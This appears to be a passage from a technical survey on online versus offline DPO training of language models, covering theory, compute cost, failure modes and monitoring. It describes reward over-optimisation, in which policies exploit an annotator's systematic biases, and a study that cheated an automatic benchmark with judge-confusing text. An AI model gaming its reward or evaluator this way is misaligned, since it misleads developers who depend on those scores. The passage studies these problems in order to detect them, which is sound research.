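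Offline DPO can shift probability to responses that the reference policy never writes. In a small example, the reference policy writes two equally good responses, A and B, half the time each and never writes C. The correct log-ratios for A and B are both 0, but log-ratios of $-0.1$ for both give the same margin and so the same DPO loss. The policy then writes A and B 45.2% of the time each and C the remaining 9.5%. The KL divergence from the reference is now infinite, but the loss does not penalise this because no pair contains C. RLHF would sample C about once in ten responses, and the KL penalty would push C's probability back down.

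A real language model gives every response some probability, so the KL divergence stays finite, but it can still be large. Song and colleagues tested a remedy called HyPO, which trains on existing pairs with DPO and also samples fresh, unlabelled responses to estimate and penalise the divergence.

| TL;DR, Pythia | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO's KL divergence | HyPO's KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
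| 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

Fresh responses can therefore help even if nobody labels them. But HyPO scored well below the 51.7% and 67.4% that Gao and colleagues measured for PPO in a similar setup, so controlling the KL divergence explains only part of the gap. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO's LC win rate was 30.7% and DPO's was 28.4%, a difference that a different random seed could produce.

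Tang and colleagues' shuffled-data experiment does not refute this argument, although it tests something they also call coverage. The saved pairs cover the responses the online policy wrote during its own run. A new policy that trains on them in a different order can drift towards responses the pairs do not cover.

Swamy and colleagues raise better objections. Adding a KL penalty to DPO does not close the gap, and methods such as SimPO do well without a reference policy. The gap remained in their own comparisons, where the online and offline runs had the same form of regularisation. The theory also applies to RLHF with an explicit KL penalty, and Song and colleagues leave online DPO and other methods that label fresh pairs to future work.

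### The argument that judging is easier than generating

Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that recognising a good summary may take a much simpler function than writing one. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, a reward model can learn to judge summaries from a dataset that is too small to teach a policy to write them. Training the policy against that reward model then restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, while offline DPO has to search through all policies.

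This would explain how using a reward model can help without adding information. It also fits two other findings. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's size. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the fresh responses barely raised the win rate, so the gain does not seem to come from having more labelled text.

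If the hypothesis is right, the online lead should vanish when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first limited summaries to two words, which makes writing much easier. A round of DPO on fresh responses then improved the offline DPO model by at most about one percentage point. Next they replaced human-like preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. Judging then requires knowing that human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Fresh responses brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

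Other explanations predict the same null results. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset covers them better and the coverage argument also implies a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to predict overlap with a reference text that is not in its input, so its labels may have been too inaccurate to help any method. A more decisive test would make judging harder while keeping the annotator accurate and the responses long.

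The hypothesis also does not directly explain the lead that Lanchantin and colleagues found. Their offline and online models learned from labels by the same reward model, so both had access to an easily learned judge. However, the reward model judged the online model's latest responses, including any new mistakes, while the offline model learned only about the starting model's mistakes.

### When fresh responses do not help

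Most of the contrary results involve a weak annotator or a weak starting model. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the preference labels, iterative DPO reached 54.4%, still ahead of offline DPO at 49.1% but behind DP3O at 59.6%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO fell to 37.6% and iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, far below its own score after the first round. In each round, the model trained on the preference model's mistakes and then generated the responses for the next round.

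*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a similar problem. It trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with online DPO, using either a fine-tuned teacher or a dedicated reward model as annotator. The model performed substantially worse with the teacher. Both annotators had 0.5 billion parameters, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

In *CroCo* (2026), which studies training across languages, offline DPO outperformed online DPO. On Danish tasks, offline DPO raised EuroLLM-9B's score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting score and fluctuated more. *CroCo* attributes this to the external reward model, which may score the current policy's responses less reliably than those in a fixed dataset. The offline gain was small, so this is weak evidence against online training in general.

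The starting model matters too. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Zephyr with no prior preference training gained more from other models' responses than from its own.

### What remains at equal cost

None of the experiments above gave offline DPO the same computing budget as the online method it was compared with. Tang and colleagues deliberately matched KL divergence instead. Swamy and colleagues matched the number of updates, but the 25 summaries per post required far more compute than the updates.

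The amount of computation depends on the number of responses. As a rough count, if a forward pass over one response is one unit, training on a response takes about three units and evaluating the reference policy takes one, so DPO needs about eight units per pair. Generating a response and scoring it with a reward model of the same size adds about two units.

| Responses generated per pair | Total cost | Relative to DPO on existing pairs |
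|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 24 | 3 |
| 25 | 58 | 7.3 |

Generation also uses hardware less efficiently than training, so the real ratios can be higher. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with eight responses, iterative DPO took 2.9 times as long as offline DPO, including the time to train the preference model. Offline DPO could have made nearly three passes over its data in that time, but extra passes are a poor use of it. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, two passes of offline DPO did worse than one pass followed by a round on fresh responses. DP3O's extra 0.6 hours produced a larger improvement.

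If offline DPO also learns from the model's own responses and each prompt comes up only once, online and offline DPO generate and label the same number of responses. The online method does so later, with a better policy. Its only extra overhead is copying weights and any time the hardware spends waiting, both of which semi-online training reduces. The advantage of fresh data is therefore not simply the result of a larger budget. With repeated passes, as in the chat experiment of Lanchantin and colleagues, an online method generates and labels new responses each time, while a fixed dataset needs only one set.

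The clearest test with an equal number of annotator calls comes from biology. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) fine-tuned a model that predicts protein structures and gave online and offline DPO the same number of queries to a scoring program. The TM-score measures how closely a predicted structure matches the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. With 100 queries, the two methods did about equally well. Offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 with 100, 500 and 1,000 queries, while online DPO kept improving and averaged 0.71 with 1,000. These results are averaged over five seeds, but they cover only one protein and use a scoring program that does not lose accuracy as the model changes.

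A comparable test on chat models would have to fix the number of reward-model calls and the computing time, and tune each method separately. For the open model *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers did the separate tuning, sweeping the learning rate, $\beta$ and batch size for both offline and online DPO. They also tried several ways of combining the two.

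## What goes wrong during training and how to detect it

Training on fresh responses can correct a policy's latest mistakes, but it can also amplify the annotator's errors. The DPO loss can keep falling during most of the failures described below, so developers need other measurements to detect them.

### Over-optimisation

An annotator's score is a response's true quality plus some error, so picking the highest-scoring of several new responses selects partly for error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the top-scoring of eight responses scores on average 1.59 points above the mean, of which 1.27 are quality and 0.32 are error.

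When the annotator prefers a response by mistake, DPO makes similar responses more likely, so the next batch contains more of the features that misled the annotator. Random errors largely cancel out over many prompts, but a systematic error, such as extra credit for a confident opening, grows every round. The model can keep adding stylistic features that the annotator overrates even when there is little correctness left to gain. Eventually these features do more harm than the remaining improvements do good, and true quality falls while the annotator's score still rises.

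To detect this, developers need a second judge that never labels training pairs. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* used an 11-billion-parameter model as this judge, and its scores showed the rise and fall in true quality described in the previous section. One cause was that the smaller preference model, which labelled the training pairs, agreed with the larger model less and less as the policy moved away from the responses the smaller model had been trained on. Agreement between the two judges on fresh pairs is therefore worth tracking as well as their scores.

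Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses should restore some of the lost accuracy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this retraining with a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions per round in place of human raters. They trained with PPO, so the numbers may not carry over to DPO, but the same problem arises for the annotator in both.

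In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest labels or a sample of fixed size. The gains shrank after the third round, and none of the methods tested eliminated over-optimisation. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, although ensembles of larger reward models came close to the results of training on all the labels.

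Wolf and colleagues also compared average scores with the full distribution of scores. The average scores of the trained and gold reward models moved closer together with each round, but within every round the distributions drew apart again at high KL divergences. Best-of-many selection takes its chosen responses from the top of the distribution, so an average can look acceptable even when the labels for those responses are wrong.

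Over-optimisation in an early round was hard to undo later. Policies that restarted from the SFT model in each round did best. Those that continued from the previous round's policy over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Iterative DPO usually continues from the latest checkpoint, so a better reward model in round three may not repair a policy that over-optimised in round one.

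The simulation understates the cost of the remedy because its gold labels are free. A held-out judge costs less than new human labels but misses any error it shares with the annotator, so a second benchmark is also useful. In REBEL's Llama 3 run, for example, only the falling Arena-Hard score suggested that the later rounds were harming the model.

### Responses that grow or shrink

Length is the easiest of these problems to measure. Tsai and colleagues report the average number of characters per response after each round of their DNO runs:

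| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, length | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B, length | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 |
| Mistral 7B, LC win rate against GPT-4o | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B, LC win rate against GPT-4-0613 | 18.4% | 33.6% | 38.7% | 38.2% |

Mistral's responses became 40% longer between the second and third rounds. Its win rate rose against one opponent and fell slightly against the other, so it is unclear whether the longer responses were better.

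GPT-4o's scoring instructions mentioned conciseness but set no explicit length limit, so a preference for longer answers could build up over the rounds. The policy did not learn to write long answers by copying GPT-4o, whose own answers to the training prompts averaged only 1,150 to 1,450 characters in the Mistral run.

Average length can also mislead, because a few very long responses can raise it. The final Llama model's median response was 2,796 characters, about 1,000 below the mean, and roughly 5% of its responses reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. The round-two Mistral model averaged 5,365 characters on AlpacaEval but only 2,951 on training prompts. The prompts differed, and so did the temperature, which was close to zero on AlpacaEval and 0.7 in training. Models are more prone to endless repetition at very low temperatures, so some of Mistral's growth in length may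 come from answers that repeat until they reach the token limit. Tsai and colleagues did not measure how many of Mistral's answers the limit cut off.

On mathematics, length can collapse instead. Lanchantin and colleagues found that both a fixed reference and faster training made this more likely, and that validation scores fell along with length. Early in training, the model's shorter solutions were more often correct than its longer ones, so the solutions labelled as preferred tended to be shorter. In a collapsing run, this continued until the responses were too short to solve the problems, whereas solutions gradually became longer in stable runs. The team suspects that the model's tendency to write either very short or very long solutions contributed, but this doesn't explain why updating the reference helps.

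There are several ways to control length. A penalty on the reward model's scores changes which responses become chosen and rejected. A penalty can also go into the loss. If training should maximise $r-\lambda|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length in tokens, the steps of the DPO derivation give

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta m+\lambda(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

where $m$ is the log-ratio margin. Suppose $\lambda=0.01$ and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. Before the first update, the loss already predicts the label with a probability of $\sigma(1)=0.73$, because length alone accounts for much of the preference. The pair's gradient weight drops from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. Neither kind of penalty can tell padding from detail that the question needs.

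In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length. They left training unchanged and corrected for this by choosing the checkpoint with the highest length-normalised reward on about 470 held-out prompts. This is simple, and the chosen models did well on benchmarks that adjust for length. But the same reward model supplied both the training labels and the selection scores, so the method doesn't correct for the reward model's other biases.

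### Loss of diversity

A policy that writes nearly the same response every time gives the annotator little to compare. The usual measure of diversity is the entropy of the next-token distribution, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, averaged over the tokens the policy generates. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of the two has probability 99%.

In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, entropy fell substantially with online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO, although the average response length stayed stable. Offline DPO showed no fall, but one may have gone undetected because the team measured entropy on the training responses, which the starting model had written in that run. Entropy fell less on chat, perhaps because a reward model gives partial credit while an answer checker only marks solutions right or wrong.

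Accuracy rose in the same runs where entropy fell, so lower entropy is a failure only when it stops further learning. For example, a policy that solves every problem half the time scores 50%, as does one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With several attempts per problem, the first policy still yields usable pairs for most problems, while the second yields none. The share of prompts that yield no pair and the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts therefore show the harm more directly than entropy does.

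Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding an entropy bonus to the DPO loss, testing four strengths between 0.0001 and 0.0005 and different refresh intervals. They could not find a reliable way to keep entropy stable and left the problem for future work.

### Falling probability of the chosen response

A DPO margin can widen while the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely. This cannot happen in the first step of training if every response has its own adjustable parameter, because that step raises the chosen response's probability. But responses in a language model share parameters, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses outside it.

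The margin between the chosen and rejected responses can grow even when both lose most of their probability. Suppose a policy has a single parameter that controls how strongly it favours worked examples. The chosen response has one example, the rejected response has none, and a third response, outside the dataset, has three. Their probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. An update that raises the parameter by 1 multiplies these probabilities by $e^1$, $e^0$ and $e^3$, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 1.7%, 0.6% and 97.7%. The chosen response's log-ratio is now $-1.8$ and the rejected response's is $-2.8$, so the margin has grown from 0 to 1.

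The policy has improved if the three examples in the third response are better than one, but it has got worse if they are padding. Offline data can't show which has happened because it never includes the third response. Online training would soon sample that response and have it labelled.

Tang and colleagues found that the chosen responses in the original preference datasets became less likely in all their runs, with the largest declines in the offline runs. The online policies still produced better responses than the offline ones, so a decline on old pairs is weak evidence of trouble in an online run. A decline on freshly sampled pairs is more worrying, because the policy was generating those responses just before the update. Developers can see either decline only if they log the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, because the margin records only the difference between them.

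When the chosen responses lose probability during training, the usual remedy is to add the likelihood term from Pang and colleagues' loss, which also helped Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. But when Lanchantin and colleagues added such a term to online and semi-online DPO on mathematics, neither validation reward nor entropy improved. They attribute this to the chosen responses not having lost much probability. The term therefore seems worth adding only when the logged probabilities of chosen responses fall.

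Dividing the term by the response's length, as in Pang and colleagues' loss, gives each token of a 50-token solution ten times the weight of a token in a 500-token one. Lanchantin and colleagues report that this can favour shorter responses, which is risky on a task where length may already collapse.

### Sudden divergence

Lanchantin and colleagues also found that DPO runs often diverged without warning. What helped was a larger value of $\epsilon$ in Adam, the standard optimiser for language models. Adam changes each parameter by roughly

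$$\text{learning rate}\times\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient and $\hat v$ a running average of its square. Developers usually set $\epsilon$ to a tiny number such as $10^{-8}$, just to avoid dividing by zero.

When a parameter's gradient $g$ is steady, Adam moves the parameter by about $|g|/(|g|+\epsilon)$ of the learning rate at each step. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, this fraction is about 0.99 for a gradient of $10^{-6}$, almost the same as for a gradient of $10^{-2}$. The parameter moves at nearly full speed even though the loss is almost flat, and if the small gradient is mostly noise, so is the movement. DPO is prone to this problem because its gradients shrink as the margins widen. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ reduces the fraction for the small gradient to about 0.01 and leaves the fraction for the large gradient at 0.99.

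The paper's runs used $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ for mathematics, $10^{-8}$ for chat and $10^{-5}$ for both together. Instead of a larger $\epsilon$, the chat runs used a tighter limit on gradient size, 0.1 rather than 1.0. A larger $\epsilon$ slows learning, which a higher learning rate can offset. The paper does not report how often runs diverged with each value, so this is more practical advice than a measured result. Logging gradient size at each update makes it easier to spot the start of a divergence and return to an earlier checkpoint.

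### Lost skills

Training for one purpose can damage abilities that the training prompts don't exercise. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model only on chat, it got worse at mathematics. They also trained on chat and mathematics one after the other.

| Online DPO on | Math500 | AMC23 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4% | 23.7% | 27.8 |
| Mathematics | 58.7% | 32.9% | 34.9 |
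| Chat | 35.0% | 15.0% | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 30.4% | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 13.2% | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3% | 31.7% | 57.1 |

The labels used in chat training don't measure whether the model can still do mathematics. The DPO loss compares the policy with the reference only on the responses in the batch, so it does little to protect behaviour on other prompts.

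The order of training also mattered. Chat training after mathematics training lowered the model's Math500 score to below where it had started. Mathematics training after chat training recovered the lost Math500 performance and also improved the Arena-Hard score, perhaps because that benchmark includes mathematics and coding questions. The combined runs could last up to 15,000 updates, ten times as long as chat training alone, so longer training may also have contributed to their higher chat scores.

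Mixing both kinds of prompt in every batch is the simplest protection, and it kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics. It protects only the skills included in the mix. The only safeguard for other skills is to run a fixed set of tests after each round.

### Misleading scores

A biased final evaluation can also hide a failed run. If the judge is the annotator or a closely related model, a trained model may score well because its style resembles the judge's. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this by training two students, each with a different teacher, and having both teachers compare the students' responses. The leakage score is the difference between each judge's win rate for its own student and the two judges' average win rate for that student, divided by that average. If the students are equally good and each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate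 and the other 40%, the score is $(60-50)/50=20\%$.

The average scores for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were:

| How the judge was related to the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| It wrote the responses | 23.6% |
| A model trained on its responses wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model of the same family and series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model of the same family but a different series wrote them | 2.8% |
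| It labelled the student's own responses for DPO | 5.2% |

Only the last row used DPO, and it is the closest to ordinary iterative DPO. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to DPO's pairwise loss, but a simpler explanation may be that the judge only chose between responses the student wrote, so the student never imitated the judge's text. DNO mixes both cases, because some of its chosen responses come from the teacher. In Tsai and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o, which was also the judge, wrote the chosen response in between 23% and 67% of each round's new pairs. Li and colleagues tested only one round of DPO, so leakage could build up over several.

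The scores also depend on which judges are compared. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two teachers, measured leakage was close to zero. This may mean that neither favoured its own student, or that both favoured the same style, which this measure would not detect.

Judges did little better than chance at recognising their own students' responses, so asking a judge whether it is biased is unlikely to help. Rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Another test used human-labelled comparisons to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students than their opponents. Adjusting its verdicts with held-out examples reduced this bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points, but changing the prompt did not reduce it. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family.

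Benchmarks can fail much more badly. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reached an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 by answering every instruction with the same irrelevant text, designed to confuse the judge. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a text, and anyone who read a few of the answers would notice it.

Even an accurate score can lead to the wrong conclusion about what caused an improvement. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined a common recipe in which GPT-3.5 writes the responses for supervised fine-tuning and GPT-4 labels the pairs for DPO. DPO raised win rates by more than ten points for some models. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses without DPO did as well or better for every model they tried. When GPT-4 both wrote the fine-tuning data and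 labelled the pairs, DPO added little or nothing.

Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback therefore came from replacing a weak teacher with a strong one. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the reason with a simulation of 100 possible responses, in which the student's typical response ranks around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Even with correct labels, training on comparisons of its own responses leaves the student below the level it reaches by imitating the teacher, because it rarely writes anything that good.

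They tested only one round of DPO, and a policy that improves between rounds might eventually outperform its teacher. Still, any project that uses a strong model as annotator should also try fine-tuning on that model's responses as a comparison. Tsai and colleagues did not do this for DNO.

### What to log in each round

- The annotator's score and a held-out judge's score on the same prompts, and how often the two agree on fresh pairs.
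- The KL divergence from the original SFT model, even if the reference policy resets.
- The mean and median response length, the share of responses that hit the token limit, and the lengths of chosen and rejected responses.
- Next-token entropy on newly generated responses, and the share of prompts that yield no usable pair.
- The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, recorded separately.
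- The size of the gradient at every update.
- Results on a fixed set of tests for skills outside the training prompts.
- A few dozen responses for a person to read, including the highest-scoring ones.
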